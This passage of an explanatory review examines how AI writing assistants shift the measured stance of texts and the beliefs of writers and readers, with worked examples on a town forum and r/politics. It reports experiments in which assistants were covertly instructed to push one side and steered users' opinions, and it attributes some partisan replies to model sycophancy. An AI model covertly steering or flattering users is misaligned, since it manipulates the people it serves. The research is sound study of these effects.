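The difference in input probably matters. In Röttger's experiment, the assistant's input always showed which side the writer was on. In the essay trial, the input often showed less of the writer's position. One participant asked how money leads to happiness, and the model began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". This participant used the answer as a source of arguments and still took a side, but anyone who had pasted it in would have handed in a balanced essay.

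Both findings could then be correct. An assistant may strengthen a stance the user gives it and write balanced text when the user gives no stance. The experiment by Liu and colleagues fits this, since models told to argue for a moderate position often produced text that a judge read as extreme. On the town forum, an assistant would make residents who type in their complaints sound firmer and residents who ask for "a post about the street closure" sound undecided.

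The scoring may also account for some of the conflict. One of the essays written without AI argues that money can lead to happiness, but only when it pays for real needs such as food and healthcare. A reader might put that at 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. A judge with three categories must label it "for" or "neutral", and a small change in wording could change the label. The essay question also invites qualified answers like this one more than a proposition about compulsory vaccination does.

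An experiment could test the explanation by varying the input while keeping the task and scoring the same. Röttger's study comes close to this design, but it has no condition that gives the assistant the topic without the writer's side.

### Editing essays from 2021

The paper that reports the essay trial also tests how models edit a finished draft. It uses 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised the essay by hand. The researchers gave the same drafts, with and without the comments, to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku so they could compare the models' changes with the student's own.

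The models changed the essays much more than the students did. When students revised their essays, the frequency of emotional words typically changed by less than 5%. The models' general revisions raised positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, and they cut pronouns by 40% to 60%. The researchers also compared the drafts with the revisions using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent each text's content. The students' changes were small and went in many directions, while the models' changes were large and went in much the same direction for every essay.

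Editing a text for grammar can also change the position it expresses. In one essay, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude, instructed to revise the essay for grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps", but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the reason now contradicts the conclusion.

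This example isn't typical of grammar edits, which were much smaller overall than the other revisions. The paper reports that even "minimal" edits caused large shifts, but its instruction for these was to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, which few people would call minimal. Without the expert's comments, GPT-5 mini moved the essays by about 0.05 in one embedding when told to fix the grammar and by 0.24 when given the "minimal" instruction.

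The researchers interpret the edits as moving essays toward support for self-driving cars, but they base this on examples and don't report how many essays changed sides. Embeddings can't provide that count, because an essay's embedding also changes when its vocabulary or arguments change. The experiment is strong evidence that models change a finished text far more than its author would, but weaker evidence about changes in stance.

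### When the tone moves and the position does not

Many of an assistant's changes have little to do with stance. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had three models from early 2026 rewrite 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style. All three moved each feature in the same direction, toward longer words, a more varied vocabulary and fewer uses of "I". The content stayed largely the same, with an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 between the originals and the rewrites, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Prompting the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by 32% but did not alter their direction.

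These stories aren't arguments for any position, so we can't tell from them whether a stance score would have changed. But stance scores often depend on the features that did change, and those changes could distort each type of score in a different way.

Stance measures based on word lists are the easiest to distort. If an essay has 40 positive and 30 negative words per thousand, and editing raises the positive words by 45% and the negative ones by 31%, both within the ranges for the student essays, the counts become 58 and 39. Positive minus negative nearly doubles, from 10 to 19, so the essay scores as much more favorable even if it makes the same case. Added length can also distort the score. If an angry resident writes a 20-word post with two hostile words, the hostile share is 10%. If an assistant expands the post to 80 words and keeps both insults, the share falls to 2.5%.

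Style and position may be correlated in the human texts used to train a classifier. If opponents of the street closure tend to write short posts full of typing errors and supporters tend to write long, careful ones, a classifier can learn to treat careful prose as a sign of support. Polishing an opponent's post would then move its score toward support. *Content Fuzzing for Escaping Information Cocoons on Digital Social Media* (2026) describes a system that exploits this weakness by rewriting posts so that a classifier reverses its classification while the meaning stays the same.

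A language model acting as judge should be better at ignoring such things, because it can follow an argument. But its verdict still depends on how it treats hedges, such as "perhaps" or "I think", and paragraphs that concede a point to the other side. If an assistant deletes a "perhaps", the text sounds firmer, but whether its position has changed is debatable. Adding "while both sides make valid points" may push the verdict toward neutral even if the conclusion is as firm as before. In the essay trial, the judge and the assistant also came from the same developer. If the two models have similar standards for a balanced essay, the judge may label essays neutral when human readers would not.

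Changing a text's tone can also change the position it expresses. *CLEAR* (2025), an evaluation of how language models rewrite arguments, notes that generated text tends to be more positive than human text, and that a more positive tone could turn an argument against something into one in favor of it. Ignoring tone altogether would therefore be a mistake, and a researcher needs to know how much of a change in score readers would also notice.

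### Rewriting old texts to calibrate the score

A researcher can measure the change in stance by scoring posts written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, having an assistant rewrite them, and scoring the rewrites with the same method. The writers' beliefs are the same for both versions, so any difference in score comes from the rewriting or from how the scoring method responds to it. Human readers can help separate the two by rating a sample of the pairs on the same scale, without knowing which version is which. If the automatic score falls by 8 points and the readers' ratings fall by 3, about 5 points of the fall are scoring error.

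In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) carried out most of this procedure. They used Twitter posts on six topics, including abortion, atheism and feminism, from a 2016 dataset in which human annotators had labeled the posts as for or against. For each topic, they drew up to 200 posts from each side and told language models to improve them while preserving the author's voice and meaning. A set of five classifiers scored every post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), based on whether its embedding was closer to the average for supporting or for opposing posts.

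The difference between the new score and the old one is the bias the model introduced. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, moved posts toward "in favor" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them toward "against". Models from other companies showed similar patterns. On each topic, the shift goes in the same direction for supporters and opponents, unlike the added extremity in Röttger's experiment, so it would change a forum's average even if the two sides were equally large.

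The opinions the models express only partly explain the shifts. The researchers also asked each model to write a statement on the topic and scored it. The opinion in that statement had a correlation of 0.41 with the bias the model introduced. The models' statements on atheism were favorable, but the models still moved people's posts against it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether their scores respond to real changes in stance by adding ideological viewpoints to the instructions. As the added viewpoint became more conservative, the bias in favor of abortion weakened and then reversed. This shows that the classifiers can detect a change in position, but polished writing may still shift the scores by a constant amount. If supporters of feminism on Twitter in 2016 wrote more formally than its opponents, any polishing would look like a move toward support. A panel of readers rating the same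 pairs could reveal such an effect.

The same approach can help explain a trend. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compares scientific texts from before and after the arrival of GPT models, and compares original texts with versions paraphrased by a language model. If a feature changes in the same direction in both comparisons, rewriting could explain the trend. Newer texts contained fewer words associated with trust, such as "confirm" and "support", but paraphrasing did not reproduce that decline. The decline probably has another cause, or comes from a kind of AI use that paraphrasing doesn't imitate.

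For the town forum, calibration could supply an estimate of the missing score, the one that assistant users would have received if they had written unaided. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe a simple assistant with the formula

$$y = m\,x + (1-m)\,\nu$$

where $x$ is the stance of the original text, $y$ the stance after rewriting, and $\nu$ the point toward which the assistant pulls everything. With $m=0.5$ and $\nu=50$, this is the assistant from the earlier example that halves the distance to neutral. In their model $m$ lies between 0 and 1. An assistant that makes opinions more extreme would need a value above 1.

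Suppose that old forum posts with a score of 70 average 62 after rewriting, and that old posts with a score of 50 average 48. Then $m = (62-48)/(70-50) = 0.7$, and $(1-m)\nu = 48 - 0.7\times 50 = 13$. In 2025 the 40 residents who used an assistant had an average of 52.5, down from 60 the year before. Solving the formula for $x$ gives an estimate of what they would have averaged without it:

$$\frac{52.5-13}{0.7}\approx 56.4$$

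If they are the same 40 people as in 2024, their change of −7.5 splits into a belief effect of about −3.6 and a rewriting effect of about −3.9.

The estimate assumes that residents used the assistant as the researcher did. If they gave it fuller drafts or rejected some of its suggestions, so that it moved every post only half as much, their unaided average would have been 54.1. The belief effect would then be −5.9 and the rewriting effect −1.6. An uncertainty of this size is realistic, since in Röttger's experiment the assistant changed readers' impressions about twice as much when it had only a rating as when it had a full paragraph. The forum's posts don't show which of these residents gave the assistant.

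## Does writing with an assistant change what the author believes?

In the calculations so far, the assistant changes only the text, and an author's beliefs change independently of it. But people often work out what they think by writing about it. If an assistant supplies some of the arguments, it could change the writer's opinion as well as the post, and part of the belief effect on the town forum would be due to the assistant.

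### Writing with a one-sided assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third of them wrote alone. The others used an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Whenever they paused, the assistant suggested how to continue, and they could accept the suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions so that its suggestions would present social media as good for society to one group and bad for society to the other.

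Paid judges labeled each sentence of the posts. People whose assistant favored social media argued that it is good for society about twice as often as people who wrote alone, and people with the critical assistant argued that it is bad about twice as often as those who wrote alone. Participants then answered a survey without any help. Of those who had used the favorable assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

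The assistants moved the posts by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores normally differ) and the survey answers by about a fifth of one (0.22 for the favorable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one). A reader of the posts would have correctly concluded that the groups' opinions had come to differ, but would have overestimated the difference.

Haste explains some of the change in the posts. The assistants moved the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, and those of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. But haste can't explain the survey answers, because the survey offered no suggestions to accept. Participants might also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but this seems unlikely to explain much, since only about 14% guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions.

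Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the writing task to ask participants what they had thought before it, because people who have just stated an opinion may feel bound to stick to it. The assistant affected those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. So people can't be relied on to remember what they used to think, and asking them whether ChatGPT changed their minds would reveal little.

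### Opinions measured weeks in advance

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, report two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. They preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. People's survey answers again moved toward the side the assistant argued for.

The first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) had 1,485 participants, who all wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone, and another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5 in favor of testing. Everyone then gave their opinion on testing in a survey that also covered unrelated topics, which helped hide the study's purpose. On a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), people who had used the assistant were almost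 half a point more favorable to testing than those who wrote alone.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with the assistant received blunt suggestions from GPT-4, which leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Participants with the assistant moved toward its position, and the control group did not move. This shows that individual people's opinions changed, which could only be inferred from the difference between groups in the 2023 experiment.

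To test whether the arguments alone would have the same effect, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had a third group in the first experiment read a list of the model's arguments before writing. This group's opinions moved less than those of people who used the assistant. The researchers conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the biased viewpoints into their own text.

That is plausible, but a list and an assistant also differ in how long people are exposed to the arguments. People can skim a list once and forget it, whereas an assistant keeps showing them its arguments as they write. *Reactive Writers* calculates from the logs of the 2023 experiment that suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds of a typical 250-second session. The assistant may therefore have had more influence just because people spent longer reading its suggestions. An experiment could test this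 by showing one group the suggestions as they write without letting them insert any.

About 30% of the people who had the assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted as well. Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". This is more ambiguous, because it could describe an average over all participants, which could shift even if the opinions of those who accepted nothing did not. If the 70% who accepted something had moved by 0.65 points and the others not at all, the average shift would have been 0.455.

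If the 30% who accepted no suggestions did end up closer to the assistant's side than the control group, the finding is stronger than it looks. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so the 30% probably included more opponents of testing than the control group did and started out further from the assistant's side.

In the second experiment, warning participants that the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift in their views, whether the warning came before or straight after writing. Without a warning, few people seem to notice the bias. Roughly three-quarters of the assistant's users called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News.

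### Judging suggestions instead of having ideas

*Reactive Writers* had 19 people write about social media with a one-sided assistant. Each participant then watched a replay of the session and explained what they had been thinking. Many said they had paused to plan a sentence, a suggestion had appeared within a second or two, and they had stopped planning to read it. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one of them said. They were asking themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion rather than what they thought about social media.

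Participants found it easy to agree with the assistant's suggestions. One had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong" and described real problems. A writer can agree with every sentence in a post even though she would never have chosen that selection of points herself. The participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit anything, but they had no say in which ideas the assistant offered.

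After accepting a suggestion, people often developed it as their own. One participant accepted a sentence about social media connecting people around the world, then added a personal experience to explain why it was true. Others argued against the suggestions. Two participants who disliked their assistant's positive tone wrote about the topics it had raised, but more negatively. An average shift toward the assistant's position could therefore include some people who moved away from it.

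The second half of *Reactive Writers* looks for the same behavior in 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, so it is not an independent confirmation. Addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in its users' posts. About half of that text was in the users' own words. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied a person's odds of writing about it by 3.97 and their odds of writing about it in their own words by 1.65.

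Those odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the person had typed. Someone who began by writing about loneliness would have received suggestions about loneliness, and would probably have written more about it anyway. Comparing people who had the favorable assistant with people who had the critical one avoids this problem, because the assistants were assigned at random. The two groups wrote about different topics, and each covered a narrower range than people who wrote alone.

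### How writing could change an opinion

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological mechanism. The simplest possibility is that people read arguments they had not thought of and found some convincing, which probably happened to some extent. One interviewee said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestions. But if new arguments were all that mattered, a list of them should have worked about as well as the assistant, assuming people read it as carefully.

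Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that arguments explain the whole effect. Persuasion should build up as a person reads more, but their participants' posts leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence. The posts are limited evidence of when opinions changed, because a person can accept a suggested opening before it has persuaded them of anything, and the survey measured opinions only once, at the end.

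A related explanation, known as *biased scanning*, is that writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind and crowds out the others. The person then answers the survey question from whatever comes to mind first. This would explain why opinions might shift even in people who accepted no suggestions, since they had still read them and could have written about the same topics in their own words. One interviewee described something similar, saying that the suggestions had drawn attention to the drawbacks and "I started thinking less about the pros". If this is the main mechanism, the shift may fade within days as the other arguments come back to mind.

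Writers may also be persuaded by what they contribute themselves. According to theories of *self-persuasion*, people find arguments more convincing when they have helped to produce or develop them. A writer who accepts a general claim and then supports it with a story from her own life has helped to persuade herself. The interviews show people doing this, but nobody has tested whether those who did it most also changed their opinions most.

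*Cognitive dissonance* is a better-known explanation. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* describes psychologist Leon Festinger's original theory, in which people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts conflict and try to get rid of that discomfort. Someone who has just written that social media is harmful, but believes the opposite, can remove the conflict by changing the belief.

Psychologists often study whether writing changes beliefs by having people write against their own opinion. In *Incidental mood state before dissonance induction affects attitude change*, participants gave a proposed four-year bachelor's degree an average rating of 1.89 on a scale from 0 to 9. A week later they wrote essays in favor of it. The experimenter produced dissonance by letting them choose whether to write the essay, since people who have no choice can blame the experimenter for what they write.

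The assistant's users were in a similar position, because they felt free to reject anything. But they mostly accepted suggestions they already agreed with, and those who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer, so there was little conflict to resolve. Dissonance may still explain some of the larger changes, but it is hard to say more. The meta-analysis *Vicarious Dissonance* points out that researchers have not settled what dissonance requires.

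*Self-perception* theory, which doesn't depend on discomfort, holds that people with no firm opinion infer what they think from what they have done, much as an outsider would. A resident with no strong feelings about the street closure may read her own post and conclude that she is mildly against it. On this account, people with weak opinions should move most. The 2023 experiment suited this mechanism because it used a topic on which the researchers expected few entrenched views. The later one included the death penalty, on which more people have firm opinions, and still found a shift across its four topics. Comparing people with strong and weak initial opinions would test the theory better.

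People might also defer to the assistant as an expert. Even when it contradicted them, only 15% of participants in the 2023 experiment said it lacked knowledge or expertise. But a warning that the assistant is biased should weaken this trust, and warnings had no effect on the shift.

### From a rewritten post to a changed belief

Most of these mechanisms imply that rewriting can lead to belief change. If the assistant alters an author's post, having written the altered version can change what she believes, and her next unaided post would then differ too. That later difference is a belief effect under the definition adopted earlier, which covers a change of mind from any source.

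Suppose that a resident's unaided posts would score 70, and that her assistant halves the distance between each post and the neutral point of 50. Let $u_t$ be the score that her post number $t$ would have had without the assistant, and $p_t$ the score of the post she publishes. If each published post pulls her belief part of the way toward itself, then

$$u_{t+1}=u_t+k\,(p_t-u_t)$$

where $k$ is the share of the gap that her belief closes. The 2023 experiment suggests a rough value of 0.4, because opinions moved by about 0.2 standard deviations when the posts moved by 0.5. This is only good enough for an illustration, since posts and survey answers are different measures and the survey followed within minutes.

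| Post | Unaided score | Published score | Rewriting effect | Belief effect since the first post |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70 | 60 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | 66 | 58 | −8 | −4 |
| 3 | 62.8 | 56.4 | −6.4 | −7.2 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 55.1 | −5.1 | −9.8 |

From the third post onward, the belief effect is larger than the rewriting effect. The assistant is the only cause of both, so it is responsible for all 13.6 points by which the third post differs from the original 70. A councillor who measured both effects perfectly might still attribute only the 6.4 points of rewriting to the assistant. If the resident stopped using the assistant after her fourth post, her next one would score about 58.

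The councillor therefore needs only the rewriting effect if she wants to know how far the posts misrepresent what residents think today. To work out what the forum would have been like if nobody had ever used an assistant, she must also add whatever part of the belief effect the assistant caused.

The assistants in Röttger's main study made writers seem more extreme, so if people's beliefs follow their posts, using an assistant could also move their opinions further from neutral. No experiment has followed people through a series of assisted posts, so we don't know whether the effects of repeated use add up, level off or wear off between posts.

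### Readers can change their minds too

An assistant can also affect the beliefs of people who never use one but read what others write with it. Röttger and colleagues tested this on 7,996 readers, who rated their agreement with a political proposition from 0 to 100 before and after reading a paragraph about it. The paragraphs came in pairs from their main study, one written by a person alone and the other with an assistant. Each reader saw four of these paragraphs, each on a different proposition, plus a fifth text on a neutral subject such as coral reefs or lighthouses.

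The assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further toward the paragraph's side than the unaided ones did. The researchers used only the pairs of assisted and unaided paragraphs in which the assistant had changed readers' impressions of the writer most or least, in equal numbers. The advantage was 2.87 points where impressions had changed most, and the researchers found no significant advantage where they had changed least (p = 0.88). The 1.41 figure is therefore an average over two extremes and may not hold for assisted writing in general.

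A smaller study tested readers' trust in authors. Each of 802 readers received 20 pence per paragraph and could give some of it to the author. The researchers told them that the gift would triple and that the author would decide how much to return. Readers gave 1.56 pence more when the author had written with the assistant. The difference was 2.49 pence where the assistant had changed impressions most and 0.58 pence where it had changed them least.

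Röttger and colleagues infer that these effects come specifically from the assistant's distortion. But they did not assign the amount of distortion at random, and their main study found that assistants changed impressions most when the person's own writing was weak. Writers who seemed unconfident on their own gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained 2.6. The pairs with the most distortion may therefore have contained the worst unaided paragraphs, and almost any competent rewrite of those would persuade more people. A fairer test would give readers several equally well-written rewrites of the same paragraph with different amounts of distortion.

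On the town forum, this route would favor whichever side posts more. Suppose all 100 posts are assisted and 75 of them oppose the closure. A resident who reads one at random has a 75% chance of moving an extra 1.41 points toward opposition and a 25% chance of moving the same distance toward support, for an average shift of about 0.7 points toward opposition. So persuasive posts from the majority could make readers more hostile to the plan even while the forum's wording grows calmer. However, the study measured opinions right after reading and did not ask readers to write anything. The change would count as spillover only if it appeared in what they later wrote.

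### Ordinary assistants and lasting change

The experiments on writers' beliefs all used assistants that were deliberately set up to argue for one side. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to know how large the effect could get. When they instructed GPT-3 to argue for one side only at the start of the text, it tended to follow participants who argued strongly for the opposite view. They fixed this by repeating the instruction just before the last sentence the participant had written.

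An ordinary autocomplete program has no such instruction and would probably have suggested text that agreed with them. It might therefore strengthen opinions that people already hold, and have the most influence over people who start a post without knowing what they think. It would still choose which arguments to suggest, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found that ordinary models can lean consistently to one side of a topic when they edit. It is unknown whether leanings of that size are enough to change a writer's opinion.

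Studies with ordinary assistants have mostly measured the text people write. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about an O. Henry short story, with or without AI suggestions that the researchers had checked for accuracy. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment, but the study did not measure their beliefs. Röttger's team also used ordinary assistants, but the main text of their paper reports no second rating of the writers' agreement. A second rating would have shown whether approving a more extreme paragraph made the writer's own opinion more extreme.

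Autocomplete also differs from polishing because its suggestions arrive while the writer is still deciding what to say, which is when the interviewees found them hardest to ignore. A person who pastes in a finished draft has already formed her ideas, and the assistant can only change how they come across or add to them. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. If most people use assistants on text they have already written, the shifts in these experiments are probably larger than those in everyday use. But the experiments don't cover people who ask for a complete post with a one-line request, who may be even more open to influence than autocomplete users or may hardly read the result.

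Nobody knows whether the shift lasts for weeks or months, as Dolan notes, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. Participants wrote and reported their opinions in the same session, so the arguments were still fresh and they may have wanted to be consistent with what they had just submitted.

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers studying persuasion by chatbots invited people from four earlier studies to a new survey, a median of 4.5 to 10 months after their conversations. Those from the first three studies answered the same attitude questions again. A similar survey of people who had written with an assistant could also ask them to write a new post on the same topic alone. Comparing these posts with new ones from the control group would measure how the belief effect changes what people write, which is what matters for a corpus. Experiments so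 far have measured the effect only through survey answers.

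## What does following the same authors over time show?

In the experiments on writers' beliefs, researchers decided who got an assistant. Nobody assigns assistants on a real forum, but usernames usually show who wrote each post, so a researcher can build an author panel and compare each person's recent posts with their older ones.

### Comparing authors with themselves

The standard way to analyze a panel is with *author fixed effects*, which give every author a separate baseline:

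$$Y_{it}=\alpha_i+\beta\,\text{Post}_t+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the score of a post by author $i$ in period $t$, $\alpha_i$ is that author's usual level, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 0 for 2024 and 1 for 2025. The researcher wants to know $\beta$, the average change within authors. The remaining variation is $\varepsilon_{it}$.

To estimate $\beta$, the researcher subtracts each author's average score from that author's individual scores. The shopkeeper's posts scored 70 and 58, so her average is 64 and her deviations are +6 and −6, a change of −12. If a neighbor's posts scored 40 and 38, his deviations are +1 and −1, a change of −2. For these two authors, $\beta$ is the average change, −7. The shopkeeper is much more hostile to the plan than her neighbor, but the subtraction removes that gap, so it doesn't affect $\beta$. A newcomer's single post at 52.5 has a deviation of zero, so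 it doesn't affect $\beta$ either.

This keeps turnover from looking like a change in individual residents. In case C, described earlier, milder newcomers replaced 40 residents and the forum's average fell by 3, but $\beta$ is 0 because the 60 who stayed did not change. The panel gives no information about why the newcomers' posts are mild, because it contains none of their older posts.

In cases A and B, all 100 residents posted in both years, and $\beta$ is −3 in each case. Among the 40 who used an assistant, it is −7.5 in each case. Each user's change is $Y(1,b_1)-Y(0,b_0)$, which is the rewriting effect plus the belief effect. The panel holds the author constant, but these users' later posts are still assisted.

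A panel can also lose many of its members. In *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) followed biomedical scientists from before ChatGPT's release to after it. Only 25.1% of those who were first author of a paper in 2021–2022 were first author of another in 2023–2024. If the angriest residents are the most likely to leave a forum, a panel covers only the calmer ones who remain.

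### Subtracting a comparison group

Something other than the assistant may have happened between the two years, such as the council's offer of free parking. *Difference-in-differences* is a method that deals with this by subtracting the change in a comparison group that did not get the assistant:

$$\text{effect}=(\bar Y_{\text{users},1}-\bar Y_{\text{users},0})-(\bar Y_{\text{others},1}-\bar Y_{\text{others},0})$$

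If the parking softens everyone's posts by 2 points, the users' average falls from 60 to 50.5 and the other residents' average from 60 to 58. The calculation then gives −9.5 − (−2) = −7.5.

The method assumes *parallel trends*: without the assistant, both groups would have changed by the same amount. If most of the users drive, and the parking softened their posts by 5 points, the assistant's true effect is −4.5 points and the calculation overstates it by 3 points. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by the same amount in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so without the assistant.

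Xu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists*, used the method on 1,869 abstracts by 501 physicists. They used Grammarly to score each abstract's English from 0 to 100. After ChatGPT's release, the average rose from 85.98 to 87.45 for physicists in non-English-speaking countries and from 87.90 to 88.25 for those in English-speaking countries. The first increase was 1.12 points larger (1.47 − 0.35). Judging by the published test statistics, chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but Xu and colleagues report a significant improvement from a fuller regression. Some physicists in the comparison group probably used ChatGPT too, in which case the subtraction removes part of ChatGPT's effect.

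Xu and colleagues did not have to separate AI rewriting from changes in belief, because a change of opinion would not plausibly explain better grammar. A study of stance must separate them, because the calculation would give the same −7.5 in case B, where the users' beliefs changed and the assistant was faithful.

### Two winters on r/politics

Wang and colleagues applied both methods to r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, using 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 authors. They compared the three months before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 with the three months after it. Their control group was the same months a year earlier, rather than people without ChatGPT. Subtracting the earlier year's change should remove anything that happens every winter.

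The sample contains only people who commented on the forum between June 1 and December 1, 2021, which excludes anyone who joined after ChatGPT's release. The researchers classified authors by the average slant of their comments from those six months, as liberal-leaning if it was below 0, conservative-leaning if it was above 0 and neutral if it was exactly 0.

The slant scores are based on phrases from the Congressional Record and run from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). "Gun violence" and "voting rights act" count as Democratic, and "gas prices" and "illegal immigrants" as Republican. After ChatGPT's release, the scores of liberal-leaning authors' comments changed by −0.0030 from the year before and those of conservative-leaning authors' comments by +0.0026, so each group moved further toward its own side. Neutral authors' scores changed by −0.0003.

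Wang and colleagues describe these shifts as substantial because they would move a median liberal or conservative comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. But a shift of 0.003 is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of slant, which is 0.035. Both descriptions can be correct because at least half of all comments score exactly 0, so a comment that moves even slightly away from 0 passes all of them.

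Comments also became slightly more civil. Hostility, a measure of how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate", fell by about 0.004 on both sides, or 3% of a standard deviation. Toxicity, a classifier's estimate of the share of readers who would call the comment toxic, fell by about 0.002, which is under 1% of a standard deviation and significant only at the 10% level in the main analysis.

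Slant shifted most among people who rarely commented. The researchers classed the most prolific tenth of authors as active and everyone else as inactive. Inactive liberals moved by −0.0082 and active ones by −0.0022, while inactive conservatives moved by +0.0072 and active ones by +0.0019. Compared with the previous year, the inactive authors' comments were also longer and scored higher on a detector of machine-written text. Wang and colleagues conclude that occasional commenters were the most likely to use ChatGPT, and that their use of it drove the polarization.

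They propose a mechanism involving replies. For replies posted after the release, they measured how far each one departed from the replier's average slant over the previous three months. Replies they classed as AI-assisted leaned further than other replies toward the side of the post being answered. This made replies to allies more partisan and replies to opponents more moderate, with a larger effect on replies to allies. They attribute the pattern to *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with what a user gives them.

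Wang and colleagues write that their results concern the content on the platform, and that text alone is not sufficient evidence of a change in people's underlying ideology. Taken at face value, the shift of 0.003 combines the effects of AI rewriting and changes in belief in unknown proportions.

### Which winter changed?

There is also reason to doubt that the shift happened. A difference-in-differences estimate is the same whether the treated group moved outward or the comparison group moved inward. The paper's regression coefficients let readers calculate each winter's change separately.

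| Authors | Change in slant, winter 2021–22 | Change in slant, winter 2022–23 | Reported effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Liberal, all | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative, all | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Liberal, inactive | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
| Conservative, inactive | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |

Slant hardly changed in the winter of ChatGPT's release. Both sides had moved toward the center the winter before, and Wang and colleagues report polarization because that movement did not happen again. They acknowledge that this is a deviation from the baseline trend, not an absolute divergence. Their result therefore depends on why both sides moved toward the center in the first winter.

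The way the researchers classified authors may be the reason. They used comments from June to December 2021, a window that includes the comparison group's "before" months (September to November 2021) but not its "after" months or either half of the ChatGPT year.

This matters because of *regression to the mean*. When a researcher selects people for their high or low scores, some got those scores by luck, which does not carry over to the next measurement. Students with the best marks on one exam usually do a little worse on the next, even if they know just as much.

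Suppose that 1,000 people have no political leaning at all and that each posts one comment per season. One comment in ten happens to contain a scored phrase, and that phrase is equally likely to be a liberal one worth −0.1 or a conservative one worth +0.1. A researcher who classes people by their comments from autumn 2021 will find about 50 "liberals", 50 "conservatives" and 900 neutrals. The liberals average −0.1 that autumn, because that is how the researcher picked them. In every later season they average about 0, like everyone else. The calculation for the liberals is then

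$$(\underbrace{0}_{\text{winter 2022–23}}-\underbrace{0}_{\text{autumn 2022}})-(\underbrace{0}_{\text{winter 2021–22}}-\underbrace{(-0.1)}_{\text{autumn 2021}})=-0.1$$

The same calculation gives +0.1 for the conservatives. Both groups seem to have moved away from the center after ChatGPT's release, although nobody changed their mind or used an assistant.

Now suppose each person posts 100 comments in the classification window. About ten of them contain a scored phrase, and the liberal and conservative phrases mostly cancel out. The "liberals" average about −0.003 in the window, and the false effect shrinks to the same size. If luck produced the polarization on r/politics, the polarization should be largest among people who comment little, which is what Wang and colleagues found.

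This is an inference from the study's published description, and nobody seems to have tested it on the data, but other results in the paper fit it. If authors' labels partly reflect luck, autumn 2021 should stand out from all three later periods. It does for inactive liberals, whose slant was higher in the later periods than in autumn 2021 by 0.0084, 0.0095 and 0.0097. The false effect should also be largest for authors with the most extreme averages in the window. The most extreme third of liberals moved by −0.0146, compared with −0.0007 for the most centrist third. Finally, the effect should grow when occasional commenters get more weight. Weighting each author's month equally, instead of each comment, doubles the effect to −0.006 for liberals and nearly doubles it to +0.005 for conservatives.

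These slant scores probably depend heavily on chance. A person could count as a conservative for complaining about gas prices once in six months. Wang and colleagues compared their scores with those of seven machine-learning classifiers, and the highest correlation implied by their figures is about 0.03. The classifiers may be poor too, but a phrase count that correlates so little with any of them is a weak basis for deciding who is liberal.

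### Do the placebo tests rule this out?

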